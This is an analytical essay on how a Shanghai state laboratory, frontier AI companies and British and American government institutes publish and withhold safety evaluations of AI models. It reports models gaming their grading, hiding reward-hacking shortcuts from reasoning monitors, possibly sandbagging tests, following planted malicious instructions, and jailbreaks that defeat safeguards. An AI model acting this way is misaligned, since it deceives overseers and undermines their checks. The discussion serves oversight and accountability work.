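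Readers therefore cannot tell from the table which zone SafeWork-R1 belongs in. The closest evidence is the risk report's result for Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct, a text-only model related to SafeWork-R1's base model. But that result may not apply to SafeWork-R1, because the laboratory's training also improved its performance on seven tests of general ability by an average of 13.45%.

### What a red verdict would require

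If the laboratory tested one of its own models and found it in the red zone, its framework would require it to suspend development "and/or" deployment. It could therefore comply with the wording by no longer distributing the model, even if it kept training a successor.

The definition of the zone also leaves out who places a model there and who can order the suspension. This matters little when the model belongs to OpenAI or Alibaba, since the Shanghai laboratory can only publish its opinion. For the laboratory's own models, the decision would presumably fall to its director, Zhou Bowen, who also co-wrote version 1.5. An outsider cannot tell from the definition whether anyone could overrule him.

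Chinese policy circles have at least discussed a power to stop dangerous work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from the World Internet Conference, a body close to China's main AI regulator, that proposes international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. These are only proposals, and they give the laboratory no immediate guidance.

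The timing of safety tests matters more because the laboratory tends to open-source its models. Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) reported that the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, the successor to Intern-S1, on February 4, 2026. An open model has to be tested before release, because its maker can't take it back once people have downloaded it, and a red verdict would then come too late to suspend much.

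Biological and chemical tests matter most for models built to help with scientific research, such as Intern-S1-Pro. Its announcement covers its design and its skill at olympiad problems in mathematics and physics, but does not mention safety tests. This is weak evidence that none were done, since announcements often leave them out. The model came out four days after the cut-off for version 1.5 of the report, but the older Intern-S1 met the cut-off and is not in the report either, and neither model has a published zone.

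### What outsiders can check

Openness gives the laboratory one advantage over most companies. Outside testers need computers and expertise to examine Intern-S1-Pro, but they don't need anyone's permission. They can also switch off safeguards or retrain the model to see what it does when it doesn't refuse, which few companies allow. Of the four conditions for a credible judgment, access is the one outsiders usually lack, and here they have it from the day of release.

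The laboratory has also made its methods fairly easy to replicate. Its researchers used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, for part of the 2025 report, and they have published their own toolkit with more than 25 test datasets. Version 1.5 includes the commands that agents typed during both failed and successful runs. The researchers acknowledge that determined attackers might get more out of the models than they did, and that in some areas they relied on benchmark scores because they had no studies of whether people do better with a model's help. Both limitations matter for a finding of "no model in the red zone", because weak testing makes a green rating more likely.

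A sceptic could settle many of the doubts about SafeWork-R1 by rerunning the tests. The obvious candidate to do this in China is Concordia AI, which runs a public monitor of frontier risks. In *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia complains that developers' assessments of their own models lack standardization and independent verification. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk (cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss of control). The highest risk index recorded for each kind rose over the year, by between 17% (chemical) and 50% (loss of control).

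Concordia does not appear to favour Chinese models. It found that the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk in every area, while the biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. On a test with 31 methods of tricking a model into harmful answers, only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80. A Chinese organisation gains no obvious prestige from reporting this, which is a reason to believe it. The findings are in slight tension with the laboratory's ranking of its own model, SafeWork-R1, above GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, though the tests were different and both results could be right. Testing SafeWork-R1 against the same 31 methods would help to check this.

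Concordia's summary names developers and model families, but not the Shanghai laboratory or its models, so it provides no outside assessment of them. In July 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced an expanded second version of the monitor. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are much more alarming than the laboratory's assessment of "manageable" six months earlier, although the models were newer and the measures were different.

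If Concordia did test the laboratory's models, it would be a more independent judge than the laboratory, because it builds no frontier models and sells no product that competes with the laboratory's. But it wrote the zones with the laboratory, and Liu and colleagues thank it for collaborating on the 2025 risk report, without saying which tests it worked on. Weibing Wang, who is listed as an author of that report, has the same name as a contributor whom Concordia lists as its own in a later paper. The laboratory's Zhou Bowen also spoke at a safety forum that Concordia hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and he took part again in 2026.

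The later paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), has five contributors from Concordia and three from Z.AI, a Chinese company whose GLM models the Shanghai laboratory tested in version 1.5. On the same page, Concordia describes itself as "independent". It probably is independent in ownership, but an organisation that helps developers write their safety rules needs their goodwill to keep doing so, and it will find it hard to conclude that rules it helped write were too weak. Moore and colleagues' agents leaned toward a client's side after only a few minutes with the client. None of this shows that Concordia has softened a finding. A reader might reasonably trust it on whether a model passed a test, but look elsewhere for an opinion on whether the test was the right one.

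### Other state builders, and the distance to the frontier

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has the most similar arrangement. It has trained a series of models, including the Emu family for text and images, and it runs FlagEval, a public platform that scores models from many developers. As in Shanghai, this raises the question of whether the academy puts its own models through the tests it sets for others.

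South Korea put its AI Safety Institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded body that has also built small Korean language models. The testers work in a separate unit of the same organization, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators did after 1961. The conflict of interest is slight for now, since nobody expects ETRI's models to be among the most dangerous.

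The US Energy Department's national laboratories combine the roles more loosely. Argonne National Laboratory has worked on language models for science, while Los Alamos partnered with OpenAI in 2024 to study how AI models might help with work in biology laboratories. As judges, the laboratories have knowledge that companies lack, especially about nuclear weapons, and the models whose dangers matter most to them belong to other organizations.

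None of these bodies leads the field. SafeWork-R1 began as an Alibaba model, and when the Shanghai laboratory picked models to represent the frontier, it twice chose company models. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters, about as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2. But size is a poor guide to ability, and the laboratory presents it as a model for scientists rather than a rival to the best general models.

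Readers may have lost little when the laboratory left its own models out of the risk reports, because the most dangerous abilities were probably in other developers' models. For the same reason, the laboratory's candour has not yet had a hard test. It has published unwelcome findings about other people's products and modest flaws in its own, but at a time when a bad result would have stopped no major launch and upset few sponsors. A state laboratory with the strongest model in its country would be under far more pressure, and the Shanghai reports are little help in predicting what it would publish.

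## What companies publish about their own models

A bad test result can hold up a major launch at a leading AI company, a pressure that the Shanghai laboratory has mostly escaped. Outsiders learn about these companies' tests mostly from the system cards the companies publish, which have grown quickly. In late March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google then published a six-page card, told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken promise was "inaccurate", and said that a fuller technical report would follow. A year and a half after the launch, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) ran to more than 90 pages.

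### Three reports from September and October 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages on the model's abilities, safeguards, alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intended) and welfare. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In the summary, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low because of incidents earlier in the year. It also cites tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

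OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins by reporting that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Before the launch, OpenAI explained how it judged the model against this threshold and said it would at first restrict the most advanced cybersecurity features to a group of testers.

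OpenAI (2026) has changed the full system card since its release, and a dated change log lets readers follow the edits. On September 22, OpenAI added results from new versions of some alignment tests, and a week later it added an appendix about "dots", a product that runs on Astra. OpenAI included advertising copy in this safety document's change log, where it describes dots as "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything".

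Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control. In the three chapters on misuse, Google describes how someone might do harm, tests the model against a critical capability level (the point at which an ability could lead to severe harm without extra protection) and states a conclusion. Each has about a page on testing by outsiders. The weapons chapter also has less than a page on whether the model recognized the tests and did badly on purpose. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

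### Which claims an outsider can check

The three reports mix claims that anyone could test with claims that readers have to take on trust.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a public test | A model's result on a set of science questions | Rerun the test on the released model |
| Safeguards work | Fable 5.1 will not do certain biology tasks | Try to get around them |
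| A dangerous ability is present | Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level | Confirm it in part, with access to the restricted features |
| A dangerous ability is absent | A model falls short of one of Google's critical levels | Disprove it by finding the ability, but never fully confirm it |
| Facts about training or internal use | AI has not significantly sped up Google's research as a whole | Nothing without the company's records |
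| Overall judgment | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk as low | Dispute the reasoning, since there is no single measurement to repeat |

Outsiders can do little with the last two kinds, as Google's statements about its own research show. In the October report, Google found that AI had automated parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process. In late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true, because AI might improve the results without making the work much faster, or the situation might have since changed. Outsiders trying to reconcile the two statements have only the company's word for each.

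Overall judgments are easier to assess when a company shows how it reached them. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, starting with the card for GPT-4. It checks whether each document connects measured behaviour to a safety claim, and that claim to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a connection is missing, readers get only a summary of the company's judgment, even if the document is otherwise candid and detailed. The paper is one person's reading and doesn't score the documents, so it can't establish how often connections are missing. Google's report on Argon does include about three pages on the assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control, which at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

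### Accurate scores and accurate safety claims

Companies report at least one kind of result accurately. The research group Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the score from its own tests. None of the differences was statistically significant. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Meta's published score for Llama 4 Maverick exceeded Epoch's by the most, at 69.8% against 67.0%.

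Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported slightly higher scores than Epoch found. The average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. With one model per company and a margin of error of four to six points on each, the comparison can rule out large inflation but not a small, consistent bias. Companies also know that anyone can rerun this test, which gives them a good reason not to cheat on it.

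A capability score becomes a safety claim when somebody uses it to support a conclusion about safety. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for one of the main AI research conferences, covers scores only when they are used this way. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from the score to the conclusion. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves 60% of a set of virology problems. With one attempt at each problem, the model solves 45%. With ten attempts, web search and a month's work on the prompts, it solves 65%. Both figures are accurate, and another team with the same access could reproduce them. The company has a reason to stop at 45%, because reaching 60% would commit it to stronger safeguards, whereas on a science benchmark it would keep trying for the highest score it could get.

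Epoch looked for scores that were too high, whereas a misleading safety test would usually produce a score that was too low. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the most informative safety tests. For example, someone with only the public product cannot rerun a trial mentioned in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic gave participants a version of Claude Mythos Preview that lacked the usual safeguards to see how well it helped them plan work with viruses, and compared them with people who used an older Claude model and people who had no AI.

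### What the reports leave out

A report can be accurate and still omit important subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models to 183 evaluations from other sources, and also drew on interviews with developers. The developers' own reporting on social harms was sparse and often superficial, and it declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

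The study concerns social impact, so it doesn't show that companies neglect weapons or cyberattacks, which take up much of the recent reports. In the interviews, developers said they often gave social impact disclosures low priority unless these helped sell the product or a regulator required them, which suggests that such incentives determine coverage. Outsiders could not fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from, who moderated it and what the training cost.

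Comparing companies' reports makes omissions easier to see. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) sets out the tests that eight companies reported for their leading models. It credits Anthropic with running the final safety tests on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers received, but notes that the company gave priority to biological risks and ran no tests for chemical ones. Such a comparison is a rough substitute for an agreed list of tests, but it doesn't reveal omissions that all the companies share.

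### Grading the companies' rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve scores on each criterion would score 54% overall.

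| Part of the framework | Median score | Best of the twelve on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The widest gap is in the last row, where a company could improve most by copying what others already do. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

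Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The imaginary developer's promise to hold back any model that doubled amateurs' success rate would have been unusually specific. Some companies judged their risk relative to competitors, so their standards could all fall together without any of them breaking a rule.

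Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promised, which may be more or less than the company does in practice, and they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company is a third of the way to being safe. One of the graders, Siméon Campos, also led the paper on which they based their criteria, so SaferAI largely graded the companies against its own idea of good practice. But the graders published a quotation and their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company could dispute individual scores.

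They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Frameworks change often. Google issued its first in May 2024 and, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), revised it in February and September 2025. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a section on past changes, which makes it easier to tell whether a revision fixed a problem or weakened a commitment.

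### Rules under pressure

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a record of commitments that companies have changed or missed. Gallagher describes several cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. One involves GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

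OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear. Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so nobody could show that the requirement applied.

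The case against Google depends on an inference. On February 12, 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model.

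xAI's case is simpler. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the rule didn't apply to a model for writing code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%.

The Midas Project looks for broken promises, so its cases can't show how often companies keep them. They do show that breaches of a precise rule are easier to identify. Anyone could compare 71.9 with 50, whereas the dispute with OpenAI was about how to read a sentence. California's SB 53 may strengthen the incentive to be vague, because it requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a company that promises little has less to violate. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but Stelling and colleagues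 find it unclear what would count as one.

Anthropic's response to that law supports this suspicion. Its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained detailed but voluntary commitments. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, and the detailed commitments stayed voluntary. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but does not bind the company to any particular safeguard. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who defends flexible laws, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

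### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". If only the most cautious company stops, the others still build the dangerous model, and the cautious one has less influence over how they do it.

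Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a reason more relevant to the company's test results. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had those capabilities could have forced a ruinous delay. He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgments. Admissions like this are rare, although this one also helped him justify a decision his employer had already made.

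If Karnofsky is right, removing the pause requirement makes Anthropic's safety judgments more believable, because the company now loses less by finding a danger. It also makes them less useful for protecting outsiders, because the company no longer has to stop when it finds one. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in September, it released the model anyway. An outside judge would ease this tradeoff, because the company could keep a binding pause rule without deciding for itself whether a model had triggered it.

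The argument about competitors is harder to assess from outside. It would justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, and Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Delaney and colleagues also point out that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at cyberattacks, became available inside Anthropic on February 24, the day of the new policy. The company didn't announce the model until April 7. The two events may be unrelated, but outsiders who judged the policy in February couldn't take the model into account.

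The decision did some damage to Anthropic's reputation. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organizers also cited the February decision, and by November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The Next Web reported that the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The two groups presumably had different reasons for signing. The statement is evidence about trust in the company, but has little bearing on whether its test results are accurate. Unfortunately, it could also discourage other developers from promising to pause, because a company that had never made that promise couldn't have drawn this particular criticism.

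Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals too. Cheng noticed in November that the roadmap listed no goal for alignment (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

### What only the builder can see

Company reports have these weaknesses, but some facts about a model are visible only to the people who train it. Companies use their best models internally before anyone else can test them, for about six months with GPT-4 and at least six weeks with Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues list what a report on that period should cover, including which systems the model could reach, how staff monitored it and what misbehaviour they observed. California, New York and the European Union have rules relevant to the risks of internal use, but developers have wide discretion over what to report. Publishing everything would be unwise, because a full account of the defences against disloyal employees would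 help such an employee evade them. Delaney and colleagues suggest giving these details to regulators in confidence.

Google's October report contains a fact that no outsider could have discovered. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high grade without doing the task, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. If the grader can see the written reasoning and penalizes any talk of shortcuts, the model may learn to stop taking them, but it may also learn to stop mentioning them.

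Google had accidentally applied such a penalty to the reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes results showing that, as training went on, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would therefore have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures all count the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

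In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. One pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. But only someone who had the records of both runs and knew about the mistake could have discovered the effect. If companies had left safety testing entirely to outsiders, other developers might never have received this warning.

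### How much a confession proves

This disclosure is weak evidence that Google is candid in general, because it did Google little harm. The error occurred in a minor run, and the result supports a policy that Google already had. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the result to explain why the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. They also disclose that Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. That is a little more awkward for Google because Argon is a product.

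An embarrassing disclosure is weak evidence that a company is candid when readers don't know how many other findings it could have disclosed. Suppose two companies each have ten embarrassing findings in a year. The candid one has an 80% chance of publishing each finding, and the selective one has a 20% chance. The candid company will almost certainly publish at least one, but the selective company also has an 89% chance of doing so (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A reader who thought a company was equally likely to be either type, and then learned only that it had published at least one embarrassing finding, should raise the chance that it is candid from 50% to about 53%.

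Readers would learn more by starting with faults that were discovered some other way and checking whether the company had already reported them. The Deep Think episode allows one such check, and if the Midas Project's inference is correct, Google did badly on it eight months before publishing the training error. Such checks need care, because a company can't report what it hasn't measured. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide misbehaviour from anyone reading that reasoning. The benchmark that revealed this did not exist when the model came out.

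A disclosure is also better evidence of candour when it harms the company's commercial interests. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached the Critical level could help sell the model, because a model that finds unknown security flaws is valuable to customers who defend networks, and OpenAI released it the same day. OpenAI gave better evidence of candour later that month, when it published a result that kept a finished model, Astra's planned successor, off the market.

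## What government institutes publish and withhold

A government institute has no model to launch, so it loses no sales when a model tests badly. The British and American institutes have both published findings on frontier models, but mostly on different ones. UK AISI's best-known reports cover American models, while nearly all the model assessments from its American counterpart, called CAISI until autumn 2026, cover Chinese models.

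### Britain's early tests

UK AISI published its first results in May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests of models already on the market, covering cyberattack, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous action. The testers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards. The report does not name the models. It also mentions that UK AISI had earlier tested a frontier model before its release, as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, but does not disclose whose model it was or what the testers found.

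UK AISI deliberately keeps some of its testing secret. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff use a code name for each main company and another for each pre-release test, and only people on a named list see the details. The institute also wants guarantees that companies will not log its questions, because a company that kept them could train its next model to answer them.

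Its procedure guards against some of the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues measured. Before a model arrives, the institute writes down its method and scoring rules and drafts a report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. This gives testers less room to decide afterwards which odd results to recheck. The plans would be more useful to outsiders if the institute published them, so that they could check whether it had followed them.

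The institute also asks for the company's test results so it can calibrate its own tests. This probably improves the institute's tests but makes its verdict less independent.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the institute's first public analysis of trends, based on two years of tests. Estimates of these trends quickly become outdated. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than even the faster trend predicted.

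### The verdict on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. Most researchers could not try the model themselves, so an outside evaluation mattered more than usual. UK AISI published one six days later.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level versions of these tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The second is a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and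 averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

UK AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

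The institute was equally careful about the model's failure. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the equipment, so the institute could learn little about the model's industrial skills. This caution seemed justified a month later, when Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

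UK AISI's tests also gave sceptics some support. On its hardest set of individual tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones twice in ten attempts, which is too few attempts to distinguish two successes from three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear gain in finding them. Anthropic was right that its model was unusually capable, though another company soon had a similarly skilled model.

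UK AISI did not state in its evaluation whether Anthropic saw a draft or could ask for changes or a delay. Anthropic probably knew the results early, because the institute aims to report its findings to a company before release. The timing also suggests that the institute had access before the announcement, since it allows one to two weeks for even its lightest round of tests and reporting. This doesn't show that Anthropic had a veto, but readers can't rule one out. The institute could easily add a sentence to each evaluation saying who saw it beforehand.

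The Mythos evaluation is also a fairly easy test of independence, because Anthropic had said publicly that its model was dangerously good at hacking and the institute largely agreed. Publishing a finding that contradicted a company's safety claims in the week of a launch would be a harder test. UK AISI showed more candour when it published a report on an incident in its own testing, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations. The incident was awkward for both the institute and the model's developer.

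### America's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published more numbers than its British counterpart on how Chinese models compare with American ones. It began with DeepSeek in September 2025.

| Models | Published | Compared with American models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, American models 8% |
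| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind | No results |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months before it | Refused none of ten tasks in building software exploits |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (joint test with UK AISI) | July 23, 2026 | Reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 | Did not stop attempts at cyberattack |

Critics charge that these reports serve American trade policy, and the DeepSeek report gave them evidence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists six key findings, three of which (performance, cost and the growth in downloads) are about competition rather than safety. The report concludes that people should prefer American products, which the Commerce Department, its publisher, also promotes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the report by announcing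 that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

The security findings are more serious. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

CAISI has since answered part of the criticism through its methods. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) stated that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, its headline cost comparison had favoured an American model by 35%.

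CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains more evidence of fairness, because it includes favorable findings and checks that an agency would have skipped if it only wanted to make a Chinese model look bad. The report describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Staff also reproduced some of Z.ai's own results to check that they had set the model up properly.

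Choosing benchmarks in advance does not remove bias in the choice itself, though, so readers have to trust CAISI's selection. The centre combines its benchmarks by estimating each model's ability on a single scale, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

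That gap depends heavily on which tests go into the scale. On public science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 60%, and on a set of abstract puzzles with restricted access, 46% and 63%. The public questions may have been in the models' training data, in which case the private tests are the better measure. But the private tests could also suit American models, and outsiders cannot run them to check. CAISI can't publish them, because the next generation of models would be trained on the answers, but it could let a second evaluator inspect them.

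UK AISI already serves as a second evaluator of cyber abilities. It tested both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tasks, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts but never gained full control of a target in 41 tests of building exploits. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 on average. British involvement makes the trade-policy charge harder to sustain against this report, although Britain is a close ally and not a neutral party.

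The joint report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the exploit benchmark, while CAISI had published 21.4% six days earlier, with a margin of error of less than a point. The gap is too small to alter any conclusion. A change of settings may explain it, since a government's score depends on its set-up as much as a company's does.

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 have a further weakness, because they compare an open model with closed ones as well as a Chinese model with American ones. The American models CAISI names for comparison are Opus and GPT models that run on their makers' servers, behind extra filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters. This is realistic for anyone who downloads the model, but CAISI acknowledged that people who use it through Z.ai's own service might get different results.

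### American models in the appendix

In 2024, before it was first renamed, the American institute tested at least one model jointly with UK AISI before the model's release. Since then, NIST's list of the institute's news has named only Chinese models as the subjects of assessments, with American models used for comparison.

An appendix to CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, includes scores for two American models. On the exploit benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. On a set of flag-finding challenges, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6%, which could be due to chance. These figures are useful government evidence in a dispute about Mythos, and they fit Epoch AI's view that it was exceptional at exploiting flaws but perhaps not in other ways.

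They also show that the centre had the access to do more. It ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do.

CAISI found that American models refused more sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did, but a model can refuse more than GLM-5.2 and still answer too many. The centre has published no comparable report on whether any American model's safeguards are good enough in themselves.

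### The halt of June 2026

The centre's freedom to publish shrank during 2026. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction. The centre would keep testing models, but for the government's own use.

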